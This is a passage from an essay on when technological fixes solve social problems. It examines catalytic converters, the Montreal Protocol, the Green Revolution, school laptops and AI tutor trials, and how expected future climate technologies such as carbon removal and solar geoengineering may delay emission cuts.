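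Meeting the conditions does not make people accept a technology. Sarewitz and Nelson noted that opposition had never stopped the long-term advance of vaccines. But in 2025 the United States recorded more measles cases than in any year since the early 1990s, mostly among unvaccinated people, even though the vaccine was as effective as ever.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to advance. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a theory to guide him or a standard device to improve. They would screen out unpromising projects by having experts score each technology from 0 to 1 on every rule and rejecting any that scored 0 on one. That screen would have rejected Volta's battery, but Volta was not trying to solve a social problem,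 whereas Sarewitz and Nelson were writing about programmes that promise to solve one fairly soon.

The rules are also hard to apply correctly. According to a blog post also called *Three rules for technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson themselves concluded that research on removing carbon dioxide from the air would achieve more than research on low-carbon energy, but solar power has since become far cheaper.

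The catalytic converter, the repair of the ozone layer, the Green Revolution and computers in schools are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how often technical remedies work. They are still good evidence about why some do.

### The catalytic converter

A petrol engine's exhaust contains unburned hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Sunlight turns the hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides into ozone, a main ingredient of smog. Ozone is harmful near the ground, although the layer high in the atmosphere protects life. A catalytic converter sends the exhaust through a honeycomb of small channels coated with platinum, palladium and rhodium, which speed up chemical reactions without being used up.

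The pollutants in car exhaust are difficult to remove together because they need opposite reactions. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide have to gain oxygen to become carbon dioxide and water, while nitrogen oxides have to lose it to become nitrogen. The converters that became standard on new American cars in 1975 carried out only the first reaction. From 1981 carmakers added an oxygen sensor and an electronic control that kept the air-fuel mixture within the narrow range where both reactions work. Crawford describes this as the first use of computer control in cars.

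By his figures, nitrogen oxides had fallen 76% from 1960s levels by the early 1980s, and hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had fallen 96%. These percentages match the 1981 federal limits for new cars, so they describe a new car's exhaust per mile, not total emissions. If Americans drive three times as many miles, a 76% cut per mile reduces the total by only 28%, and a 96% cut reduces it by 88%. Regulators therefore had to keep tightening the limits. But the air did improve. Ozone in Los Angeles has declined since peaking in the late 1960s, despite growth in population and driving.

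The catalytic converter existed in basic form long before carmakers used it. In 1954 Eugene Houdry, an engineer who had developed catalysts for refining oil, demonstrated a small air-purifying box coated with platinum and said that engineers could remove the danger of exhaust pollution "if we want to". Clean air laws in California and then across the United States forced carmakers to cut emissions in the 1960s and 1970s. They first tried cheaper measures, such as adjusting the spark timing, and General Motors showed two steam cars in 1969. None of this was enough to meet the emission limits due for 1975.

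The twenty-year gap arose partly because Houdry's converter was not ready for cars. Engineers still had to make it survive years of heat and vibration, and in one early test the engine sucked in the converter's ceramic pellets and was ruined. Lead in petrol also coats the converter's metals and stops them working, so the government had to make petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. But carmakers had little reason to solve these problems before the law gave them one.

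The catalytic converter meets Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions almost as well as a vaccine does. It cleans exhaust whether or not drivers know about it, and measuring emissions at the tailpipe shows whether it works. But manufacturers can cheat the test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

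Part of the burden fell on people who did not breathe the cleaner air. Crawford calculates that miners had to dig about a ton of rock for each car. In the 1970s, when Black miners worked under apartheid, one South African company took on 10,000 more miners to supply General Motors alone. The converter also doesn't help the climate, because it turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide.

### The ozone layer

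The refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer were a successful safety measure. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled just as well without catching fire or poisoning people. Midgley demonstrated this to an audience in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

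CFCs satisfied all three rules. The gas itself removed the danger, anyone could count the deaths from leaks, and engineers already had a standard refrigerator to put it in. But the rules apply only to the problem people set out to solve, and nobody in 1930 had reason to think a refrigerant could harm the upper atmosphere. This seriously limits the rules, because a remedy can satisfy them all and still cause a larger problem that nobody anticipated.

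The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs were stable enough to drift up into this layer, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine isn't used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring.

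In 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Good substitutes were not yet on the market. DuPont, the largest producer, had dropped its research on them in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, once regulation looked likely. As substitutes arrived, governments tightened the treaty until it became a ban. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and set up a fund to pay the costs of poorer ones. Every country has now joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances that the treaty controls.

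The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so recovery over the Antarctic is expected to take almost eighty years from the signing of the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Jason Crawford and David Deutsch are right that people can solve problems they did not foresee, but in this case the damage continues for decades after countries agreed on the remedy.

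The next generation of refrigerants, hydrofluorocarbons or HFCs, contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they do warm the climate. Over a century, the most common one traps about 1,500 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The CFC it mostly replaced traps more than 10,000 times as much, so the treaty also slowed global warming, although it was not designed to do that. Critics sometimes overlook this when they present HFCs as a fix that merely swapped one disaster for another.

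In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades. The 2022 assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Many manufacturers are now switching to refrigerants that break down within days. Some of these break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which stays in water for a very long time. Scientists advising the UN have judged the amounts too small to do harm so far. Each problem in this series has been less serious than the one before it, which fits Crawford's idea of progress, although governments had to intervene twice.

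The law was still needed after substitutes became available. From about 2012, emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were higher than they should have been. Scientists later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam because it was cheap, even though legal alternatives had been on sale for years. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

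### The Green Revolution

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall, and with a lot of fertiliser their heads grow so heavy that the plants fall over. In the 1950s and 1960s breeders in Mexico and the Philippines developed short varieties with stiff stems that could carry more grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

In *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), the economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimated that the Green Revolution's new crop varieties raised yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. They compared countries that benefited at different times because breeders improved the crops suited to their land earlier or later. They also estimated that average income in developing countries would have been 17% lower in 2010 if the Green Revolution had come ten years later.

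They also estimated that a ten-year delay would have added 223 million people to the population of the developing world, because higher incomes reduced birth rates by more than they reduced death rates. At least for the period they studied, this counts against the idea that cheap food creates a progress trap by increasing the number of people who depend on it.

The best evidence on mortality comes from Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020), who studied 600,000 births in 37 developing countries. They estimated that the Green Revolution's new crop varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points from a starting level of 18%, a reduction of about 13% to 29%. The effect was larger for boys and for poor families.

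The depletion of groundwater is just as well documented. The new varieties did best with irrigation, and farmers in the Indian state of Punjab now pump out over one and a half times as much groundwater each year as rain and rivers replace. The government also encourages this by buying rice at a guaranteed price and giving farmers free electricity for their pumps, which makes it profitable to grow a water-intensive crop in a dry region.

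In 2009 Punjab tried to save water by forbidding farmers to transplant their rice before June. This delayed the harvest and left less time to clear the fields for wheat, so farmers burned their straw over a shorter period in late autumn, when the air over northern India is still and smoke lingers. The ban created a new problem, as critics say solutions do, but it was a law rather than a technology. Policy has also harmed the soil, because India subsidises nitrogen more heavily than other nutrients and many farmers therefore apply too much of it and too little of the rest.

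Critics have long argued that the Green Revolution's seeds mainly helped farmers who could afford wells and fertiliser. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007) ask more generally, in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, whether new technology in an unequal society tends to benefit affluent and powerful people most. In 1995 the economist Donald Freebairn reviewed more than 300 studies of the Green Revolution and found that about 80% of those that addressed inequality reported an increase. But many of them looked at the early years, when only larger farms had adopted the seeds. Later research in parts of southern India found that small farmers had caught up. Studies of farmers also leave out the benefit of cheaper grain, which helps poor people most because they spend a larger share of their income on food.

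The seed met Sarewitz and Nelson's rules only in some places. It supplied most of what was missing where farmers had irrigation, roads and a buyer, but it depended more on such conditions than a vaccine does. By 2000 the new varieties covered about four-fifths of the land under the main food crops in Asia but only about a quarter in sub-Saharan Africa, where less land had irrigation, farmers grew a greater variety of crops and breeders had started later.

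### Laptops in Peru

In 2005, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced One Laptop per Child, a project to give every child in poor countries a cheap, tough computer. They promised a price of $100, but governments paid about $200. Peru bought the most laptops, about 902,000, at a time when it was spending about $460 a year on each primary school pupil.

The Peruvian government chose at random which rural schools would receive laptops first, so researchers could fairly compare schools with and without them. After 15 months, the researchers found no effect on learning. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues followed 531 schools for ten years to see whether the laptops helped once teachers had longer to adapt. *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025) reports no significant effect on test scores or on how many children finished school or went to university.

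Cueto and colleagues found no effect, and their study was large enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to only the 52nd percentile. Some comparison schools also received laptops from 2011, which could have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same in the years before that.

There were even hints of harm. The share of pupils moving up to the next grade each year fell by one percentage point. In their 2024 draft, Cueto and colleagues also reported that fewer pupils finished school on time. They warned that this could be due to chance because they had tested so many outcomes, and they gave it less weight in the final version.

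Researchers used a survey of 140 schools to look for the reason. Teachers were supposed to receive 40 hours of training, but it did not improve their computer skills, and they used the laptops only a little more in class. Children used the laptops at home and became much better at operating them, but hardly better with ordinary computers and no better on tests of reasoning. The laptops came with about 200 e-books and no internet connection. In a separate study of Peruvian schools that gained internet access, test scores rose slowly, by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations after five years. That study was not a randomised trial, but it suggests that the type of technology also mattered.

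### AI tutors

Unlike a laptop, an AI tutor can detect that a child has misunderstood fractions, so AI tutoring is a better test of whether a machine can provide most of what makes teaching work.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students 13 or older. Google DeepMind and its partner Fab AI randomly chose half the mathematics classes in each school and grade to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teachers planned the lessons, put students in pairs to work with the AI, and led a discussion afterward. These classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. But with only 48 classes, the estimate is imprecise, and the true gain could be from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

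Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google estimated that each standard deviation of prior skill added about 0.2 to the gain, so a student one standard deviation above the average would have gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below it about 0.06.

Google was testing its own product, though it hired an outside firm to write and score the tests. Google insists that the result is "not a technological fix", because the teachers' planning was as essential as the AI. This is plausible, but no class used Gemini without a teacher, so the trial cannot show how much the teachers contributed. Each school also had a helper on site to charge the devices and deal with faults, and an ordinary school would have to pay for that help.

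*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools with students who were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, students spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. Students in those grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other researchers have found for Khan Academy without AI.

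Almost all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but the students did not use it noticeably more.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers to anchor on 0.14, the estimated effect on students who took part for a full year. It is a fair estimate for a school that keeps its students in the programme, but it does not show that the AI contributed anything. The programme was still good value, at about $15 per student a year. Human tutoring has an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars.

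In the third trial, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Among sections of the same course, students with access to an AI tutor received final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 36th percentile. The drop was larger for students whose parents had not been to university. Activity on the course website also fell by 0.9 standard deviations.

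When Liu and colleagues included courses that had no matching section, the estimated loss shrank to 0.29 and was less certain. The fall in website activity is also hard to interpret, because students who ask the tutor questions have less need to open the course pages. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, considers the study important but questions its obvious interpretation. The trial had only thirty instructors, which is a small number when so much depends on how each of them teaches.

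*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the opposite result. Students gained 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, when instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses. The quality of the AI probably does not explain the difference between the good and bad results. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers gave students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance test for postgraduate study, an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. AI can tutor well when students sit down for tutoring, which the Tennessee students mostly did not do.

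### Does technology only amplify what is already there?

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, worked on many projects to improve schools with computers. In his book *Geek Heresy* (2015), he concluded that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions people and institutions already have but does not supply missing ones. On this view, a computer helps a good school but does little for one whose teachers are absent or overwhelmed.

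The Sierra Leone trial fits amplification best, because students gained in proportion to their initial skill. The results in Peru also fit, since the laptops did nothing for schools where few teachers knew how to use them. But amplification implies that well-run schools should have gained from the laptops, and an average effect of zero does not show whether they did. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found no sign that stronger students gained more, although they could rule out only large differences.

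The losses in Maryland are harder to explain. If the tutor amplified students' desire to learn, their grades should have risen. Toyama could answer that it amplified their desire to get through the course with less work. He may be right, but he could explain any result this way unless someone measures what students want before they get the technology.

A trial in India comes closest to testing the idea directly. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, tested the effect of giving schools more support in using Khan Academy, across 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh that all had access to it. Learning rose substantially with the same software, which supports Toyama's claim that the institution matters more than the device. The trial also shows that an institution's weaknesses can be remedied, because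 outsiders supplied the organisation that the schools lacked.

The software can also provide some of that organisation. In another experiment, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, required some students to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Students who had the AI tutor as part of this routine showed the most promising results on a later test, although the gains were only marginally significant.

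Toyama's amplification thesis does not hold for all technology. A catalytic converter cleans the exhaust of a driver who does not care about smog, and a vaccine protects a child who is afraid of needles. Both supply something that was missing. Even in Sierra Leone, teachers told Google that Gemini had taught them new ways to explain familiar topics. The thesis works best for tools that do nothing until somebody uses them well. Sarewitz and Nelson would expect a fix to fail in the same cases, because the technology itself does too little to cause the result.

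### How much of the credit belongs to the law

The catalytic converter and the new refrigerants let people drive and use refrigerators as before, as Weinberg thought a good fix should. Governments had to force a small number of companies to change, rather than persuade millions of people. A handful of carmakers sold most American cars, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

This complicates Sætra and Selinger's definition of a techno-fix, which allows only minimal use of political power to change an individual's behaviour. The converter fits that definition if the individual is the driver. But the government used a great deal of power on the carmakers, and without it drivers would probably have waited much longer for cleaner cars. Howard Scott made a similar mistake about his streetcars. The failed ordinances targeted passengers, and he did not ask what one targeting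 the streetcar companies would have done.

Laws also fail when people lack the technology to comply. From 1307, English kings tried to ban the burning of coal, but Londoners had no good substitute, and in the 1600s the writer John Evelyn was still comparing the city's smoke to hell. Conversely, carmakers did not use Houdry's catalytic converter until a law required cleaner exhaust.

Cleaner air required both law and engineering, and taking away either would remove most of the improvement, so it makes little sense to credit a percentage to each. A more useful question is which of the two was missing at the time. For smallpox it was at first the vaccine. For car exhaust in 1954 it was mainly the law. It was also the law for CFCs, since DuPont resumed its search for substitutes when it expected limits. For hunger in India in 1965 it was the seed, although the government had to provide the irrigation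 and guaranteed prices that made the seed worth planting.

In schools, neither technology nor law can easily make students engage with their learning. A government can provide an AI tutor and set aside school time for it, as schools in Tennessee did for some students who were behind in mathematics, but no law can make a student ask the tutor why an answer was wrong.

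## Does waiting for future technology delay action on climate change?

Governments and companies often base climate plans on machines that hardly anyone has built, whereas laws on car exhaust followed the technology. Waiting also does more harm than it did with smog, because smog clears within days once the exhaust stops, while carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45 °C. People emit about 42 billion tonnes a year, so ten more years at that rate would add roughly 0.2 °C.

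Two mechanisms can make a technology cut emissions less than its supporters expect. Mitigation deterrence happens when people, companies or governments weaken or postpone emission cuts because they expect a future technology to reduce emissions instead. The rebound effect happens when people use a device more because improved efficiency has made it cheaper to run. Deterrence can do harm even if the technology never arrives, whereas rebound happens only after people have bought a technology that works.

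Economists measure rebound as the share of the expected saving that disappears:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose someone drives 10,000 miles a year in a car that does 25 miles to the gallon, and so burns 400 gallons. A car that does 50 would save 200 gallons over the same distance. But each mile now costs half as much in fuel, so the owner drives 12,000 miles, burns 240 gallons and saves only 160. The extra driving has cancelled 20% of the expected saving, a loss known as the rebound. The new car would burn more than the old one only if the owner drove over 20,000 miles. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this had happened with coal, because better steam engines had led British industry to burn more of it.

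Most rebounds are smaller than that. The energy researcher Steve Sorrell reviewed the evidence in 2007 and concluded that the rebound for household heating and driving in rich countries was probably below 30%. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and also counted wider effects, such as drivers using the money they save on fuel to buy flights. They concluded that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the energy saving. These wider estimates depend heavily on economic models, but even if the pessimistic ones are right, efficiency usually saves some energy.

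### What people do when they hear of a remedy

Researchers often call mitigation deterrence "moral hazard", a term from insurance, where a shopkeeper who is well insured against theft may be less careful about locking up. To test for this effect, researchers tell some people about a climate technology, tell others about something else, and compare how much each group supports cutting emissions. Some of these experiments concern carbon removal, which uses forests or machines to take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it. Others concern solar geoengineering, which would reflect a little sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

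The best-known evidence that future technology can deter climate action is about carbon removal. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues surveyed 984 American adults. Those who read about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, or about burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, saw climate change as less of a threat. The team inferred that this reduced their support for climate policies, which is weaker evidence than a direct fall in support. Kim Wolske, one of the team, told the University of Chicago that the effect appeared even among moderates and liberals. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect. The same four researchers later ran two more experiments and found very small effects or none, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022).

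Whether solar geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions depends largely on how it is described. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, an overview from a website about sunlight reflection, describes an experiment that tested negative, neutral and very positive accounts of it. Support for cutting emissions fell only when people read that geoengineering was a "great solution" and that little more would be necessary.

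Some researchers have found that learning about a future technology increases support for climate action rather than reducing it. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts* (2021), Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues asked Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax, after telling some of them about solar geoengineering. Those who had read about it were more likely to say they would vote yes, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. A German team had found in 2016 that similar information made people willing to pay more to offset their emissions. However, both teams adjusted their results for answers that people gave after reading the text, which can bias a randomised experiment.

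Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tried to avoid several such weaknesses. They registered their analysis in advance, hid the study's purpose by including texts on abortion and gene editing, and gave 2,284 Americans real money, up to 30 pence each, to keep or donate.

| | Read about solar geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read nothing about climate |
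|---|---|---|---|
| People | 910 | 678 | 696 |
| Gave to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering readers and those who read nothing about climate was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out an effect on donations of five percentage points or more in either direction, which is equivalent to a third of all the donors. They can therefore exclude a large deterrent effect on the public but not a modest one.

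Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, showed about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements for an American environmental group and counted likes and newsletter sign-ups. Advertisements that mentioned geoengineering or carbon removal did about as well as ordinary climate messages, except when the wording or the messenger was extreme. However, liking an advertisement takes very little commitment, and Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, which Wagner had co-directed, helped to fund the study.

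*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans and also found no significant change in support for climate policies. But people who read a balanced account of geoengineering became 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology would solve global warming without large emission cuts, so solar geoengineering seems to frighten people about as much as it reassures them.

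That balance could shift if the technology improved. In a laboratory game, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, had players decide how much to spend on cutting emissions when they could also use geoengineering. Having that option generally raised spending on emissions cuts, but spending fell significantly as the experimenters made geoengineering more effective and its results more certain. The players who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to spend less on cuts. This fits the survey in which only the "great solution" reduced support. If this pattern holds, the reassuring results from today's surveys may not last once geoengineering becomes reliable.

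None of these experiments studied the companies and governments that make most of the decisions, but some companies have said openly what they hope for. The oil company Occidental is building plants to capture carbon dioxide from the air. In 2023 its chief executive, Vicki Hollub, said the technology gave her industry "a license to continue to operate" for another 60 to 80 years.

### How future carbon removal entered the plans

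Governments rely on computer models that search for the cheapest way to meet a climate target. Most of these models discount future costs, so an expense counts for less the later it falls. At a discount rate of 5% a year, spending $200 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in fifty years counts as about $17 today. If the target is a temperature in 2100, the cheapest plan may therefore be to emit the tonne now and pay to remove it later, rather than spend $30 to avoid emitting it.

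The modellers also had to assume that carbon removal would work. In DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's climate model, emissions can fall by at most 100% until 2150 and by at most 120% afterwards, so removal simply becomes available then. *Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering* (2019) points out that this also assumes the first tonne removed costs no more than the last tonne avoided. Other modellers relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 2014 assessment had 116 scenarios with a good chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. Pete Smith and colleagues reported in 2016 that 101 of them used removal technologies in the second half of the century.

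*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that people remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 5% of emissions. Established methods, mostly planting and managing forests, account for 99.9% of that. Newer methods removed about 2 million tonnes in 2025, roughly what the world emits in 25 minutes. The most ambitious scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5 °C need 70 million tonnes from them in 2030, so the amount they remove would have to double every year. It has been growing by 40% a year, and in recent years companies have built only a fifth of the capacity they planned. The market is also fragile, since Microsoft bought 82% of the credits from these newer methods and has recently adjusted its pace of buying.

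Capturing carbon dioxide at power stations and factories, which prevents new emissions but does not remove old ones, has also fallen behind. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA) called for 100 large projects by 2020. In 2020 the industry's own institute counted 26 in operation.

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, then at Lancaster University, argued in 2020 that repeated promises of new technology had made each previous failure look less serious and allowed governments to postpone difficult decisions. Around the 1992 Rio summit, governments promised to stabilise the climate and looked to energy efficiency, nuclear power and forests. In the years of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, they set percentage cuts in emissions and looked to cleaner fuels and carbon capture. As the targets changed to concentrations of carbon dioxide, then to total emissions and finally to temperatures, modellers added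 burning plants for energy with carbon capture, and other ways of removing carbon dioxide.

McLaren also estimated that this could add up to 1.4 °C of warming. He counted carbon removal that is promised in place of emission cuts but never happens, side effects such as using captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil, and emission cuts that people abandon because they imagine someone will offset them. The estimate depends on his assumptions about how often each would happen.

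Governments have made promises and then missed them, but this does not show that the promises caused the delay. Oil companies, voters who dislike fuel taxes and governments that want others to act first would have slowed action anyway. *A Precautionary Assessment of Systemic Projections and Promises From Sunlight Reflection* (Low and Honegger, 2022) reports some evidence that, for certain methods, the prospect of future capture is already replacing present emissions cuts. Nobody can observe a world in which modellers never thought of carbon removal, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

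One practical way to limit this delay is to set separate legal targets for emission cuts and carbon removal, as Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*. A country then cannot make up for missing one target by promising more of the other. The European Union's climate law does this in part by limiting how much removal can count towards its 2030 target. In *Beyond 'doing both'*, Markusson complains that people who say the world needs both cuts and removal rarely explain the proportions. Edwards and colleagues report that emission cuts account for at least 80% of the fall in net emissions to zero in the cheapest scenarios that meet the Paris Agreement's goals.

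### Reflecting sunlight

David Deutsch would put geoengineering ahead of emission cuts, and there is good reason to think it would cool the planet. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and lowered global temperatures by about half a degree for a year or two. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*, an assessment by Britain's national academy of science, found robust evidence that a globally coordinated programme could reduce average temperatures. But such a programme would not stop the oceans becoming more acidic, and an uncoordinated programme could make some regional climates worse.

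Solar geoengineering would also commit people to continuing it. According to the University of Exeter's summary of the Royal Society's assessment, temperatures could rise by 1 to 2 °C within a couple of decades if a programme stopped abruptly while greenhouse gas levels were still high. Researchers call this termination shock. It makes solar geoengineering an unusually dangerous substitute for emission cuts, because the warming it hides grows each year that people keep emitting.

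*The Geoengineering Put* (November 2026) uses an economic model to show how the deterrence might work. In the model, geoengineering at first lowers the carbon tax, which helps fossil fuels. If everyone is certain that the programme will continue, it also reduces research on both clean energy and carbon removal. If the programme might end suddenly, research on removal recovers, because only removal can eliminate the warming that geoengineering hides. But in the main version, removal research stays lower than it would be without geoengineering until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with about 430 today. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including an ideal policymaker who responds sensibly to risk.

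No government has started using solar geoengineering, but research is expanding. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a company founded in Israel, raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. Opposition is growing too. Harvard researchers gave up a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after years of protest, and Tennessee and Florida have banned the practice. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering: Assessing Risks in the Era of Planetary Security* (2025) notes that supporters usually present it as an emergency measure that would buy time for faster emission cuts.

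Critics doubt that people would use the time well. *Solar radiation modification*, from the climate policy institute Climate Analytics, argues that no governance framework could make geoengineering safe and just, and that even discussing one risks making it seem normal. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counters with the example of ocean iron fertilisation, which involves feeding plankton iron so that they absorb carbon dioxide. Opponents warned that field trials would be a slippery slope, but more than a dozen trials raised doubts about its effectiveness and concerns about side effects, and policymakers lost interest. Research can therefore reduce interest in an unpromising technology, but Cherry's game suggests that research with good results would make deterrence more likely.

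### The bet that paid

Supporters of technology can point to the falling costs of solar power and batteries. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. Most climate modellers did not expect this, including those who had counted on carbon capture that never came. Rupert Way and colleagues checked 2,905 projections of solar costs for the 2010s and found that the average projected fall was 2.6% a year, while the actual fall was 15% a year.

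Solar panels became cheap because people bought them when they were expensive. Each time the total number of panels ever made doubled, the price fell by about 20%. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, a panel costs about 11% of its original price (0.8<sup>10</sup>). Government policies supported the early doublings. American programmes bought panels for satellites and funded research after the oil crisis of 1973, and Japan subsidised rooftop systems in the 1990s. From 2000, Germany guaranteed anyone who installed panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years and charged the cost to electricity customers. Chinese manufacturers then built huge factories to meet the demand.

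Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in solar panel prices between 1980 and 2012. Private buyers played a larger role in the development of batteries, because people paid high prices for them in laptops and phones before carmakers needed them. Subsidies and rules in China, Europe and California later sped up the market for electric cars. The ecomodernists were therefore right to hope for better solar panels and batteries, and right that governments would have to pay for part of the improvement.

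It made sense for a single household to wait until solar panels were cheap, but if every household and government had waited, the panels would have stayed expensive. The German policy and a plan to remove carbon dioxide in 2070 are both bets on technology, but Germany cut some emissions in the meantime and learned each year whether its policy was working.

Cheap solar panels have not been enough to make global emissions fall. OECD's *Enabling success and transformative change* reports a survey in which climate experts expected market-driven technological progress, without further policy, to deliver only 11 to 12% of the change needed to meet the Paris goals. Experts inside government gave similar answers to those outside it, who might be expected to favour policy. Both groups may be underestimating technology, as solar forecasters did.

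### What AI might save and what it uses

AI is the newest technology that people expect to help with climate change. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) surveyed its possible uses, including research on solar geoengineering, with a warning about moral hazard. Since then, several organisations have estimated how much AI could reduce emissions in total.

The largest estimates of how much AI could cut emissions rely on the most assumptions. In 2025 the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, road transport, and meat and dairy. Much of this cut depends on the assumption that AI would help people adopt cleaner products faster, for example by improving meat substitutes. In a 2023 report commissioned by Google, the Boston Consulting Group put the potential at 5 to 10% of global emissions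 by 2030. It first published that range in 2021, based on its experience with clients, who are not a representative sample of the world's emitters.

In April 2025 the IEA made a more cautious estimate that wide use of existing AI applications, such as software that finds methane leaks or runs factories more efficiently, could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 5% of the energy sector's total. It added that nothing currently ensured such wide use, and that rebound could cancel part of the saving, since people may drive more if software makes driving cheaper and easier.

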